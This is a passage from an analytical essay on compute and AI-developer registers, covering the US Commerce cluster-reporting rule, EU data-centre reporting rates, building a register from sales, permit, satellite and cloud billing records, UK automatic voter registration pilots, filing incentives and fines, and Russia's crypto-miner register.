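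The cluster threshold was also high compared with the model threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second can perform that many in a year, again at 40% utilisation. That is roughly 8,000 chips at 16 bits, a thirteenth of the hardware needed to trigger a cluster report. BIS would still have heard about the run if the developer reported it. But one purpose of a compute list is to provide a check on developers who don't report, and the rule provided no such check for clusters between 8,000 and 100,000 chips.

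### Objections, and what became of the rule

BIS invited comments on the quarterly schedule, the thresholds, and how to collect and store information that it called extremely sensitive. Chaudhry supported the rule but thought it relied too much on what companies chose to disclose. He wanted a registry of large groups of chips, down to the individual processor, and a duty on data centres to report how many chips of each model they held. He also wanted developers to name the hardware they had used for each reportable run. This last proposal is modest but would fill a large gap, because it would link entries on a list of developers to entries on a list of compute owners and let BIS notice when one of the two was missing.

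The opposite objection is that the government would be asking for too much. Sastry and colleagues saw a danger from spies in any compute register, and it would be greater here because companies would also have to describe their security measures. The Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that BIS relied on, protects such answers from publication, but it wouldn't prevent hackers from stealing them.

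The legal basis was also open to challenge. The act lets the president collect information to assess whether American industry can support national defence. BIS argued that arms makers would need frontier models, so the government had to know how many companies could build them and whether the models were reliable. That argument plausibly justifies a survey but less clearly justifies a permanent quarterly duty, although the act does allow the president to gather information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise".

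President Trump revoked the executive order in 2025, before any reporting duty for cluster owners had become final. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not finalised, though its copy of the text dates from November 2024, so the listing is weak evidence about later events. But a proposed rule isn't binding, and this one took its thresholds from the revoked order, so there is probably no general federal duty to report a cluster today. New York's act applies to developers, so it doesn't cover a company that only rents out chips.

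The Defense Production Act remained in place after the order was revoked. BIS could therefore send another mandatory survey to companies it selects, as it did in January 2024, without waiting for Congress.

### The European Union's data-centre reports

The EU set up its data-centre register to save energy, not for AI safety, but it is a useful test of whether owners of large computing sites come forward. A regulation that the European Commission adopted in 2024 requires operators to report any data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, meaning the power that its computing equipment can demand. The first deadline was 15 September 2024, and since 2025 it has been 15 May each year.

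The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), which the consultancy EY and two research institutes prepared, lists what operators have to send:

- the names of the data centre, its owner and its operator;
- its location and the date it opened;
- its type, which can be enterprise (a company's own), colocation (tenants bring their own servers) or co-hosting (customers use the operator's servers);
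- its installed power, floor area, and energy and water use;
- the capacity of its servers and storage, and its data traffic.

The parent directive also required data centres to publish much of this information themselves, including the owner's name, unless it was a trade secret or the site served only defence or civil protection. According to the Green Web Foundation's *What we’ve learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe*, data centres claim that the information is a trade secret. They must still send it to the authorities, but the European Commission publishes only aggregated figures on its dashboard. The EU therefore has a list of data-centre owners, but outsiders can't check it for missing names.

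Germany's Energy Efficiency Act sets a stricter threshold of 300 kilowatts. The Uptime Institute (2024), which advises and certifies data centres, noted that only Germany and the Netherlands collected the first round of reports themselves and passed them on.

### How many reported

By June 2025, the Commission's consultants had data from 770 of an estimated 2,199 data centres in the EU. Reporting rates varied widely between countries.

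| Country | Estimated data centres | Reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Czechia | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| EU total | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

Outside Germany the share was only 25%. Six countries supplied no usable data, although one of them, Estonia, sent ranges instead of exact figures for three sites.

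The 35% measures completeness only roughly, because both numbers include sites that didn't have to report. Only 608 of the 770 were known to be above 500 kilowatts. The rest were smaller or hadn't stated their capacity, which determines whether they have to file. The 2,199 also includes an unknown number of small sites. Counting only the 608, completeness would be 28% if all 2,199 sites were above the threshold and 41% if a third were below it.

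The estimate of 2,199 is shaky. No government could tell the consultants how many data centres were on its territory, so they relied mainly on Data Center Map, a commercial directory in which listing is voluntary. For Germany, another directory they consulted gives 529 sites instead of 456, which would lower the German share from 73% to 63%. The member states had introduced a duty to notify without a list of who had to notify, so they could not have written to the missing operators.

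Some of the gaps in reporting had harmless causes. The scheme was new, and operators had trouble uploading files in bulk. Germany and the Netherlands sent their data late, and Ireland struggled to set up a system to collect it. But operators also had little to fear, since the Green Web Foundation knew of no consequences for failing to report.

The early Dutch results suggest another problem, that some owners may not realise the rule covers them. The Uptime Institute found 80 Dutch sites in the published reports, of which only three were enterprise data centres, the kind a firm runs for its own use. Firms that rent out space know they are in the data-centre business, but a bank or manufacturer with a server hall may never have thought of itself as a data-centre operator, and so may not have looked for the rule. An AI company that builds its own data centre would also be in the enterprise category,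 but it is much more likely to know what it owns.

The Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) reports that the second round, in 2025, ran into concerns about confidentiality and that the quality of the data is still in doubt. The Commission may soon give operators a better reason to file. In September 2026 it proposed that its database should automatically produce an energy label, graded A to G, for each reporting site, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026). If customers come to expect the label, a site without one may lose business. This incentive would probably work better on colocation firms, which compete for tenants, than on a company that uses its data centre only for itself.

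### Why electricity is easier to check than chips

A data centre operator can read the electricity meter for the whole site, but it has to ask its tenants about their chips. There may be hundreds of tenants, each adding and removing servers without telling anyone else. The EU requires colocation operators to collect server information from tenants, and the Uptime Institute (2025) concluded that the requirement "has proved to be unworkable". Tenants may consider the data their property, and their contracts often forbid the operator to pass it on.

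Server capacity figures are also hard to add up, because the industry measures ordinary processors and graphics processors (the type that includes most AI chips) in different units. The duty to report IT equipment covers only what operators installed after 6 June 2024, according to *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the European Data Centre Association (EUDCA). A chip that was running before then can go unreported until someone replaces it.

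The electricity data were much better. About 97% of the sites that reported gave a usable figure for total energy use, and 94% gave one for installed power. An official can also compare these figures with outside records, such as the grid company's connection agreement and the electricity bills.

Even without outside records, the figures can be compared with one another. IT equipment can't use more energy than the whole building, yet some sites reported that it did, as Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute, one of the institutes behind the Commission's assessment, told Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*. Installed power can be tested in a similar way:

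- The average site reported 17,075 kilowatts of installed IT power. Its IT equipment used 15.5 million kilowatt-hours in the year, which is a steady draw of about 1,760 kilowatts, or 10% of capacity.
- The median figures were 1,287 kilowatts of capacity and a steady draw of about 610, or 48%.

A gap that large between the average and the median suggests that a few operators entered their capacity in the wrong unit, perhaps watts instead of kilowatts. An official could find those entries in minutes, but a wrong chip count would not stand out in the same way.

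Electrical capacity is still a poor indicator of AI computing, since most large data centres hold general-purpose machines and the three EU types do not distinguish AI sites. Installed capacity is also only the maximum a building can use, so the building could be half empty. And each generation of chips does more computing per megawatt, so the clusters that meet a fixed megawatt threshold gradually become more powerful than its authors intended.

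The EU database could help narrow the search because operators report both the installed power and the floor area of their computer rooms. The medians give about 0.8 kilowatts per square metre, and AI chips usually use much more power in the same space. If the 30,000 chips occupied 10,000 square metres, the density would be 3 kilowatts per square metre, high enough to justify a visit. The Uptime Institute's suggestion that operators report graphics processors separately would be more direct, but it depends on the same tenants who haven't been answering.

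### The thresholds side by side

Scher and Thiergart suggested a one-megawatt threshold for data centres. They assume that 1,000 H100 chips consume about a megawatt, which allows a comparison with the other thresholds. The times below are for a site exactly at each threshold, filled with H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit speed.

| Threshold | H100 chips | Time for 10²⁵ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
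|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 300 kW | 300 | 2.6 years | 26 years |
| EU, 500 kW | 500 | 1.6 years | 16 years |
| Proposed, 1 MW | 1,000 | 290 days | 8 years |
| Commerce rule, 10²⁰ operations a second (about 100 MW) | 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

The Commerce threshold is thus about 200 times higher than the EU's. The EU list includes many sites that could never train a frontier model alone, but the Commerce list would have left out some that could do so within months.

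One megawatt is a reasonable compromise for a list with a security purpose. A site just below it would need most of a year to reach even the EU's threshold for models. A developer hiding a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about eight such sites to finish in a year, and they would have to work together over slow connections.

### Who files for the 30,000 chips

In the earlier example, a holding company's subsidiary owns 30,000 chips, a host supplies the building and power, and a cloud company rents the chips out. Suppose all the companies are American, the subsidiary bought the chips after the Commerce rule took effect, and the network is fast enough to count. For the last column, suppose the building is in the EU.

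| Firm | Commerce rule, counting at 16 bits | Commerce rule, counting at 4 bits | EU duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding company | No | Probably not | No |
| Subsidiary | No | Yes | No |
| Host | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Cloud company | No | Unclear | No |

At 16-bit precision, the cluster is below the American threshold, so none of the four has to file. The developer would still have to report its training run if the run used more than 10²⁶ operations.

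If the chips can train at 4 bits, the cluster is over the threshold and the subsidiary has to file because it acquired the cluster. It's less clear whether the host and the cloud company have to file, because the rule covered anyone "coming into possession" of a cluster but didn't define possession. The host has the chips in its building, and the cloud company decides who uses them. If all three filed, BIS might count 90,000 chips where there were 30,000, unless it compared the addresses. Each might also assume that one of the others had filed. Requiring the chips' owner to file and to name the host would avoid both problems.

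In the EU the answer is simpler, because the host runs a 30-megawatt data centre and must report it. The host must name the data centre's owner and operator on the form, and it is both. It must also include the capacity of its tenants' servers, but not the tenants' names. An official who wanted to know who owned the 30,000 chips would have to ask the host.

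## Building a register from existing records

California has regulated frontier developers since 1 January 2026, but it doesn't require them to register and keeps no list of them. Its law, SB 53, has the same compute and revenue thresholds as New York's. A company above both thresholds has to publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

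Companies that obey SB 53 identify themselves through these documents. If a company publishes nothing, the state has to work out on its own whether the law covers it. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only after showing that the company was over both thresholds. New York has the same problem with companies that haven't registered, but unlike California it publishes a list, so employees and competitors can notice a missing name.

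If California wanted a list, it would have to compile one from records that others keep for other purposes, an approach called catch-all registration. No government appears to run such a register of AI developers or compute owners yet. Most of the evidence on how well it would work comes from researchers who map data centres and from councils that register voters.

### From records to entries

Suppose a law tells an authority to list everyone who owns AI chips with a combined speed above 10¹⁹ operations a second, counted at 16 bits. With chips that each do 10¹⁵, the line is 10,000 chips. The authority would go through six steps:

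1. Collect every record that bears on who had AI chips on a fixed date, such as 31 December.
2. Match the names that refer to the same firm.
3. Remove double counting by working out which records describe the same chips.
4. Add up the compute of each owner.
5. Enter every owner above the line provisionally.
6. Write to each of them with the evidence, and allow time to correct or contest the entry.

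If names are matched too strictly, an owner with 12,000 chips recorded under three spellings of its name is counted as three owners with 4,000 each, all below the threshold. Loose matching can merge two unrelated firms with similar names into one large owner. A tax or company number on every record would prevent most of these mistakes, but invoices and permits don't always include one.

The authority also needs legal powers to obtain the records, to use them for a new purpose, and to register a company that hasn't filed. The European Commission's power to designate models is similar to the last of these. The second is easy to overlook, but confidentiality rules may stop a customs office from sharing a very useful file.

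### What each record proves

| Record and holder | What it proves | What it leaves open | How an authority gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales ledgers (chip and server makers) | A buyer took a number of chips of a known type on a known date | Who has them after a resale | A power to demand business records |
| Customs declarations and export licences (government) | Goods crossed a border; a licence also gives the declared end user | Domestic sales, and anything that happened after delivery | Permission to share files between agencies |
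| Customer and billing records (cloud companies) | A customer rented a number of chips for a number of hours | What the customer ran on them, and sometimes who owns them | A reporting duty or a subpoena |
| Connection agreements (grid companies) | A site can draw a given amount of power | What the power is for | A power over utilities, often through the energy regulator |
| Building and generator permits (local government) | Someone applied to build on a site, with a given backup capacity | Whether the plan went ahead unchanged | Often none, because many are public |
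| Accounts (companies) | A group spent a given amount on equipment | Which chips, where, and in which subsidiary | None if published; otherwise a demand |
| Satellite images (commercial vendors) | A building with heavy cooling stands on the site | Who owns or uses the chips | None; anyone can buy them |

Sales ledgers are the best place to start, because few firms sell AI chips and those firms record the quantity in every sale. But ledgers miss chips that are never sold. Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres, and the authority would need records from the factory that made those chips to count them.

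Researchers don't have access to the ledgers. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the research organisation Epoch AI based its database of chip sales on financial reports and analysts' estimates. Epoch AI published the database in January 2026 and put the total computing power of the AI chips counted worldwide at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips.

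Customs records are less precise than ledgers because customs codes cover broad classes of goods, so an AI server may have the same code as an ordinary server. An export licence has more detail, but an American company doesn't need one to buy chips for use in Texas.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their backup diesel generators pollute the air. The permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each, and the application often includes blueprints, an address and the name of the facility's owner. Backup capacity used to be a good guide to a site's peak demand, but it is now less reliable because many of the largest AI sites install much less backup than they would need to run at full power.

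Satellite images show whether the developer built what it had planned. Unlike warehouses, AI data centres have rows of cooling units, backup generators and a nearby substation. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans to estimate how much power the computers inside can use. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated their capacity at 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a figure in a permit. Epoch AI expects its estimates of computing power demand to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

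Some mistakes have been much larger. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, though a single building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

No single record is enough. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns against relying on permits and company publications alone, and recommends satellite images as an independent check. For the large site in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI and Oracle are partners, Epoch had six sources on power, with figures ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147.

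### What cloud companies can already see

Most of these records concern buildings and hardware, so they help the authority list compute owners. To list developers, it needs cloud companies' customer records. For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of large and small cloud companies and interviewed six of them to find out what data they collect.

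All cloud companies know each customer's name, billing address, payment details and the internet addresses it connects from. Customers can fake much of this, but they can hardly alter the chips and hours recorded on their bills. Cloud companies also monitor power use and traffic between machines to keep the service running well, and some record how heavily each chip is used. Cloud companies normally can't see the customer's code and data.

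Heim and colleagues conclude that cloud companies could probably distinguish large training runs from other work without inspecting the contents of either. A frontier training run keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. They cite an experiment in which software trained on more than 3,000 recorded jobs distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy.

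That result comes from jobs that researchers mostly ran themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and real customers are more varied. Even 95% accuracy may not be enough. Suppose 1,000 customers rent large clusters and 20 of them are training frontier models. A test that is right 95% of the time for both groups would flag 19 of the 20, along with 49 of the other 980, so most of the flagged customers would not be training frontier models. This would be a serious problem if flagged customers were registered automatically, but much less serious if they were only asked a question. Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers to declare what they are running and investigating cases where the software's classification is uncertain.

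### Know-your-customer reporting

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a reporting scheme based on this information. Like banks, cloud companies would have to check their customers and report suspicious ones, but only customers whose total use passes a compute threshold. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the compute used to train GPT-4, which they estimated cost about $50 million, and reviewing it regularly.

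The scheme measures use in chip-hours, the number of chips rented multiplied by the hours, which is how cloud companies already bill. Each of the invented developer's 30,000 chips, running at 40% of its peak speed, performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. A run of 10²⁶ operations therefore takes about 69 million chip-hours, and the developer uses 720,000 chip-hours a day. Egan and Heim propose warnings at points such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, which would come around day 48 and day 77 if the threshold were 10²⁶ operations. If the provider hadn't finished its checks by day 96, it would have to cut the developer off.

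The checks cover the company's registered address, directors, tax number and beneficial owners, what the computing is for, and anyone the customer is subletting it to. The tax number would be especially helpful for a register because it makes names much easier to match across several providers.

Billing totals overstate the compute used to train a model. Egan and Heim note that developers repeat and refine their work, so their total use may be two to four times what the final training run needs. A customer that rents enough compute for 10²⁶ operations may therefore have used only 2.5 to 5 × 10²⁵ to train its model, which is below New York's threshold. A provider that assumed the chips ran at full speed would also count 10²⁶ operations after 39 days, when the chips would actually take 96. A large number of chip-hours is a good reason to write to a company, but it doesn't prove that the company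 belongs on a list of developers.

To fill a register, the scheme would also have to make providers report the names of all customers above the threshold. As proposed, providers would keep records on all these customers but report only those that fit a "high-risk" profile, such as companies on US sanctions lists or with unexplained funding. A well-known American laboratory might never be reported unless it asked for far more compute than current leading models use, which is another suggested risk factor.

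**Privacy and trade secrets.** Cloud companies promise confidentiality, and some offer services designed so that even they can't see a customer's data. Egan and Heim accept that a scheme that weakened this would provoke a backlash from industry. They reply that their scheme relies on the details of a customer's order and bill, so no one has to inspect code or data. That reply seems sound to me for measuring how much compute a customer uses, but it doesn't extend to finding out what the compute was used for.

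**Competition law.** A developer could stay under the threshold by splitting its work among several providers, as some bank customers split deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. Providers could catch this by comparing customer lists, but American antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors. Egan and Heim point out that US regulators have accepted companies sharing information about cyber threats. They also suggest a cryptographic method, private set intersection, which lets two companies find their shared customers without revealing the rest. Splitting a run also makes training less efficient, because training works best on one large, closely connected cluster.

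US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion complying with financial-crime rules in 2022. Egan and Heim expect a far smaller burden for compute providers, since only a handful of customers would qualify. Qualifying orders cost tens of millions of dollars and usually go through a sales team, so the provider already has to know who is paying.

Some of the largest developers are harder to register this way because they are their own cloud companies, with no customer to check and no bill to send. Egan and Heim say it could be desirable for such companies to keep the same records on themselves, and Heim and colleagues would not let a company avoid the requirement by calling its use internal. But Egan and Heim think requiring this would probably take a new executive order, because the 2021 order they hoped to build on covers only cloud services. The identity checks that the Commerce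 Department proposed in early 2024 were narrower still, applying only to foreign customers.

The authority would also depend on the providers' honesty. American regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules for banks between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Catch-all registration spares the developer from filing, but the provider still has to report and may also neglect to do it.

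### How much compute researchers have located

Epoch AI has come closest to carrying out the first few steps of the procedure for the whole world, using mostly public records. At launch, the 13 American sites in its database of data centres held about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, which *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives as roughly 15% of the chips delivered worldwide. By 16 September 2026, the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44%, according to *AI data centers*. The estimate for 3 December 2026 was 46%.

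Epoch, a small team without legal powers, has therefore found nearly half of the world's AI compute. This isn't directly comparable with the 35% that the EU's compulsory reporting reached, because the EU figure is a share of sites rather than of computing power. Finding the few largest sites quickly raises the share of computing power covered.

The 46% is also very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%, because both the compute at known sites and the world total are estimates. Epoch infers the compute at most sites from their power and the chips their owners were probably buying at the time, and it estimates the world total from its sales database. An authority that could demand chipmakers' sales records would know the total much more accurately, and therefore how much compute its register was still missing.

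Epoch's older dataset of GPU clusters, or AI supercomputers, covers less. The website Tech Jack Solutions said in June 2026 that it covered 10–20% of global performance.

Epoch says that even when it has located a site, images may not show who owns the chips. It also says that it sometimes doesn't know who uses a site or how much of it they use, because the rental deals are often secret. Its coverage is weakest for sites below 100 megawatts, so the hypothetical 30-megawatt building could easily be among the missing half.

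### The 30,000 chips go through the procedure

Suppose the subsidiary bought its chips through a reseller, which imported them in servers of eight. The authority collects these records:

| Record | Name on it | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker's ledger | Reseller | 30,000 chips |
| Customs declaration | Reseller | 3,750 servers |
| Holding company's accounts | Holding company | About 30,000 chips |
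| Generator permit | Host | 30 megawatts |
| Cloud company's billing records | Developer | 30,000 chips for 96 days |

The subsidiary, which owns the chips, isn't in any of them.

An official who starts from the ledger will list the reseller as the chips' owner, even though it sold them months ago. The customs declaration matches the ledger because the importer filled it in from the same invoice, so it isn't independent evidence. A rule requiring two matching records would not prevent this error unless it also required the records to come from different sources.

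The official might also count the cluster twice. The holding company reports about 30,000 chips in its accounts, and the authority may well enter it alongside the reseller. The register would then show 60,000 chips instead of 30,000. If the threshold were 10,000 chips, one cluster would produce two entries. Neither firm would meet a threshold of 50,000 on its own record, but if the authority later traced the reseller's sale to the subsidiary and added those chips to the holding company's, the double count alone would put the group on the register.

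Product names can cause the same error. Nvidia's GB200 is a "superchip" that contains two B200 processors, but according to Epoch AI, people who write of 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 B200s. An official who took the phrase literally would double the total. Sites can be ambiguous too. Epoch treats buildings as one data centre if they share a hardware owner or operator and are close together, usually within 10 kilometres. An official who merged its data with a list that counts each building separately could easily enter some clusters twice.

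Electricity is a good check on double counting, because a 30-megawatt building can't power 60,000 of these chips. Even an estimate from satellite images, which could be off by a factor of 1.4 either way, would put the count between 21,000 and 42,000. That would probably expose the mistake, but it wouldn't show who owns the chips.

The authority has to write letters to correct both errors. The reseller has a strong reason to reply, because it doesn't want duties that belong to someone else, and it can most easily get off the list by producing its invoice to the subsidiary. The host could also say whose equipment it houses. The authority then replaces the reseller with the subsidiary and deletes the duplicate. If nobody replies, both errors remain in the register.

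### What happens when the authority fills in the form

Britain uses a similar method to keep its electoral register up to date. Every year, councils check who lives at each address. Since 2020 they have first compared the register with government benefits data and, if they wish, local records such as council tax. If everything matches, the council sends the household a letter listing the people registered there. Nuneaton and Bedworth Borough Council's *How we carry out the annual canvass* tells residents they needn't reply if the details are correct. Councils seek a reply from the other households, sometimes by knocking on doors.

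The UK government's *Canvass Reform Impact Assessment* forecast savings of about £20.3 million a year. In the Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities' *Evaluation of the Modern Electoral Registration Programme* (2024), 69% of the authorities that responded said they could run a more efficient canvass and 7% said they couldn't, but only 31% of authorities responded. Some staff worried that they were missing changes at homes that didn't have to reply. They were also less satisfied with the register's completeness and accuracy than before the reform. The evaluation cites separate research by the Electoral Commission, the elections watchdog, that found little change in completeness or accuracy.

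The canvass mostly checks existing entries, but pilots in Wales added people who had never applied. They are the closest test of catch-all registration with measured results. The Electoral Commission's *Automatic registration pilot evaluation*, published in December 2025, describes how councils searched their own records for unregistered residents. Anyone who appeared in two sets of records, or in one set of education records, got a notice and had 60 days to opt out.

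Three councils sent 15,312 notices, and 138 people, or 0.9%, opted out. The councils added just over 14,500 voters and about 1,500 people aged 14 or 15 who would be able to vote later. In March 2026 the MP Jeremy Wright told Parliament that the annual canvass had so far removed 83 of these roughly 16,000 people from the register (Wright 2026, *Electoral Register*). All 83 were in two of the three areas, and the canvass wasn't complete. A council learns of a wrong entry only if somebody at the address reports it, so the true error rate is probably higher than the 0.5% these figures imply, but nothing suggests that it was large.

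Completeness was much worse. A fourth council, Carmarthenshire, tried to recreate its existing register from local records. It matched 95% of the properties but only about 60% of the voters, mainly because council tax records usually list just the person who pays the bill. A register of compute owners built from permits and images would probably also include most of the large buildings but miss many of the owners.

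The two-record rule helps explain both results. In Powys, 96% of the potential voters found through travel passes weren't in the council tax records. Many of them may have been eligible, but the council couldn't add them from one record. An authority that wants fewer wrong entries has to accept more omissions, or send ordinary invitations to register to the people it can't confirm, as the Welsh councils did.

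Some of the practical lessons carry over directly:

- Councils had trouble matching people who used different first names, or fathers and sons with similar names. Matching worked better for properties that had a unique reference number, and company numbers could do the same for firms.
- The Electoral Commission wants the first notice to go on paper to the address, so that the people living there can report a mistake. A register of compute owners could write to the building as well as to the company's head office.
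- It also recommends a period shorter than 60 days. In 60 days, the 30,000 chips could perform 6 × 10²⁵ operations, well over half of a run that would count as frontier training in New York.

The Scottish Government also learned from planning the canvass that records used for matching need to be highly accurate but don't have to cover many people. That makes sense when a missed match only means an extra letter. For a catch-all register, coverage matters much more, because a missing record can mean a missing owner.

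Ministers now want to extend the approach. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Direct Registration Survey* describes a power in the Representation of the People Bill 2026 to register people who have not applied, after they are sent a written notice and a deadline passes. Central government data could help establish who is eligible.

The low opt-out rate in Wales is weak evidence of how companies would respond. Being on the electoral register lets people vote and places almost no burden on them, so even someone whose entry is wrong has little reason to complain. A register of compute owners would impose duties on the companies listed. Those listed wrongly would object, but so would some listed correctly, and the authority would need staff who could tell which objections were valid.

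## Who fails to notify, and what other registers show

New York and the European Union both leave companies to work out whether they have to file. A company that should file may not know that the rule covers it, may know and choose not to file, or may file false information.

Each kind of failure needs a different remedy. A company that doesn't know about the duty will usually file once somebody writes to it, so the authority needs a good mailing list more than a large fine. In New York, a small laboratory inside a retail group could easily miss the duty because it may not realise that the group's revenue counts as its own. A company that chooses not to file weighs the penalty against the chance that anyone will notice. A check for missing names won't catch a false filing, such as one that names a shell company as the owner, so the authority has to compare the form with somebody else's records.

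Tax figures give a rough idea of how missing filings compare with wrong ones. Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* breaks down the $696 billion in US taxes for 2022 that taxpayers didn't pay voluntarily and on time. People who filed no return on time account for $63 billion, people who filed but understated their tax for $539 billion, and people who reported their tax but didn't pay it on time for the remaining $94 billion. Wrong returns cost more than eight times as much as missing ones. The figures measure dollars rather than people, and many of the wrong returns are honest mistakes, so the ratio won't carry over to AI. But an authority that asks for more information should expect more of it to be wrong. New York's form doesn't ask about models, so it leaves little room for wrong answers.

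### When filing pays

A company that cares only about money will file when

p × F > C

where p is the chance that the authority finds out, F is the penalty and C is the cost of disclosure. That cost includes any fee, the staff time, and whatever the company loses once officials and rivals know about it.

New York's fine of $1,000 a day comes to $365,000 a year. That is 0.073% of revenue for the smallest company the act covers, with revenue just above $500 million, and about 0.002% for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

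The registration fee makes the fine look even weaker. In the earlier example, eight developers share the state's costs and each pays $1.3 million a year. A company that hides for a year and gets caught owes the same $1.3 million plus the $365,000 fine, or $1.665 million. If it isn't caught, it pays nothing. Even if the form takes no time to fill out, filing is cheaper only if the chance of being caught is above 78%.

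| Chance of being caught within the year | Daily fine above which filing is cheaper |
|---|---|
| 90% | $400 |
| 78% | $1,000 |
| 50% | $3,600 |
| 25% | $10,700 |
| 10% | $32,100 |

The fine is probably high enough for the most famous laboratories, because they can't expect to hide. It deters little-known companies least.

These calculations assume that the fine accrues from the missed deadline. If DIGIT could charge only for the days after its hearing, a company could wait for the hearing, file the next morning and owe only the fee. But the calculations also leave out the Attorney General's larger penalties, which a company that hides completely risks as well. One $1 million penalty would lower the break-even chance from 78% to 49%.

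McKernon and colleagues think a fixed fine is hard to set for an industry that includes both small teams and very rich companies, so their first suggestion is a percentage of turnover. A fine of 2% would cost the smallest covered company $10 million, and the company would save money on average by filing if the chance of detection were above about 12%. Their precedents include Meta's €1.2 billion fine in 2023, about 2% of its turnover, and the $2.3 billion that Pfizer paid in 2009, about 4.6%. But Meta had broken the rules on transferring personal data and Pfizer had promoted drugs for unapproved uses, which are more serious than failing to file a form. Britain's register of overseas entities, which they also cite, is a closer match, and its penalties are fixed or daily sums like New York's.

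### Courts and reputation

A court order could cost a company much more than the fine. Section 1428 bars unregistered developers from operating in New York, but it is unclear who could ask a judge to enforce the ban. The Attorney General might try section 63(12) of the state Executive Law, which lets her seek an injunction against a business that persistently breaks the law. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about $1.4 million a day. If a tenth of that came from New York, a three-day halt to its business there would cost more than a year of daily fines.

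Reputational pressure can push companies to register only if outsiders can see who is missing. With New York's published list, a journalist could spot an absent laboratory in minutes, and investors could ask about it before putting in money. The EU's data-centre scheme creates no such pressure, because the Commission publishes only totals. Even in New York, the pressure will mostly affect companies that people already expect to find on the list.

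### Income that somebody else reports

The best evidence on when people tell an authority the truth comes from tax. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) analyses an experiment on more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. Tax officials thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The following year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen taxpayers from both halves.

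The audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had already reported to the authorities, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. The threatening letters increased self-reported income but had no effect on income that third parties reported. This suggests that most people report their wages honestly because they would be caught if they didn't.

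The American figures follow the same pattern. According to the IRS's *Federal Tax Compliance Research* (2023), which used data from 2014 to 2016, the share of income that taxpayers misreported depended on how much the tax authority could already see:

- 1% when a third party reported the income and withheld tax from it;
- 6% when a third party reported it but withheld nothing;
- 55% when there was little or no third-party reporting, as with most sole traders.

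Neither study randomly assigned which income a third party would report. Sole traders differ from employees in other ways, and some may have chosen their work because it leaves no paper trail. The gap between 1% and 55% therefore probably overstates the effect of third-party reporting itself. The effect of the Danish letters is firmer evidence, because officials chose at random who received them.

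The figures describe individuals, and the IRS warns that it lacks data on companies. A rate anywhere near 55% seems unlikely for frontier developers. A large training run is harder to hide than a plumber's cash income, because hundreds of employees may know about the run and any of them could report it.

The mechanism carries over to AI developers better than the numbers do. When the invented developer rents its 30,000 chips, the cloud company's bill can serve the same purpose as an employer's wage report, because the developer will find it hard to deny a run that its supplier has already described to the authority. A laboratory that owns its data centres is more like a sole trader, because nobody else reports what it does. It might also be worth DIGIT writing to every company that could plausibly be training a frontier model to say that it intends to check, which would cost almost nothing.

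### Registers of cryptocurrency miners

Cryptocurrency mining is the closest case of owners having to declare computing hardware. Miners earn digital coins by running specialised machines day and night, which uses a great deal of electricity. Since November 2024, Russia has required companies and sole traders to join a Federal Tax Service register before they mine.

More than 1,500 miners had registered by February 2026, according to Vedomosti's *ФНС сообщила о легализации свыше 5500 майнеров* (2026). The tax service counted another 4,000 individuals who may mine without registering as long as they use no more than 6,000 kilowatt-hours a month. That limit equals a steady draw of about 8 kilowatts, roughly what eight H100 chips consume.

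It is hard to say whether 1,500 is a good result, because the tax service doesn't know how many miners there are. An official note to a March 2026 bill, reported by Vedomosti, compares 1,489 registered miners with an estimated 50,000 people and companies who may be mining, which would make the register 3% complete. But this is a rough expert estimate, and it includes individuals who don't have to register. A tax official quoted on the accounting site Klerk expected only about 1,500 more miners to join. If those were all the missing miners, the register would be about 50% complete. The tax service's own figures therefore imply that the register is anywhere from 3% to 50% complete.

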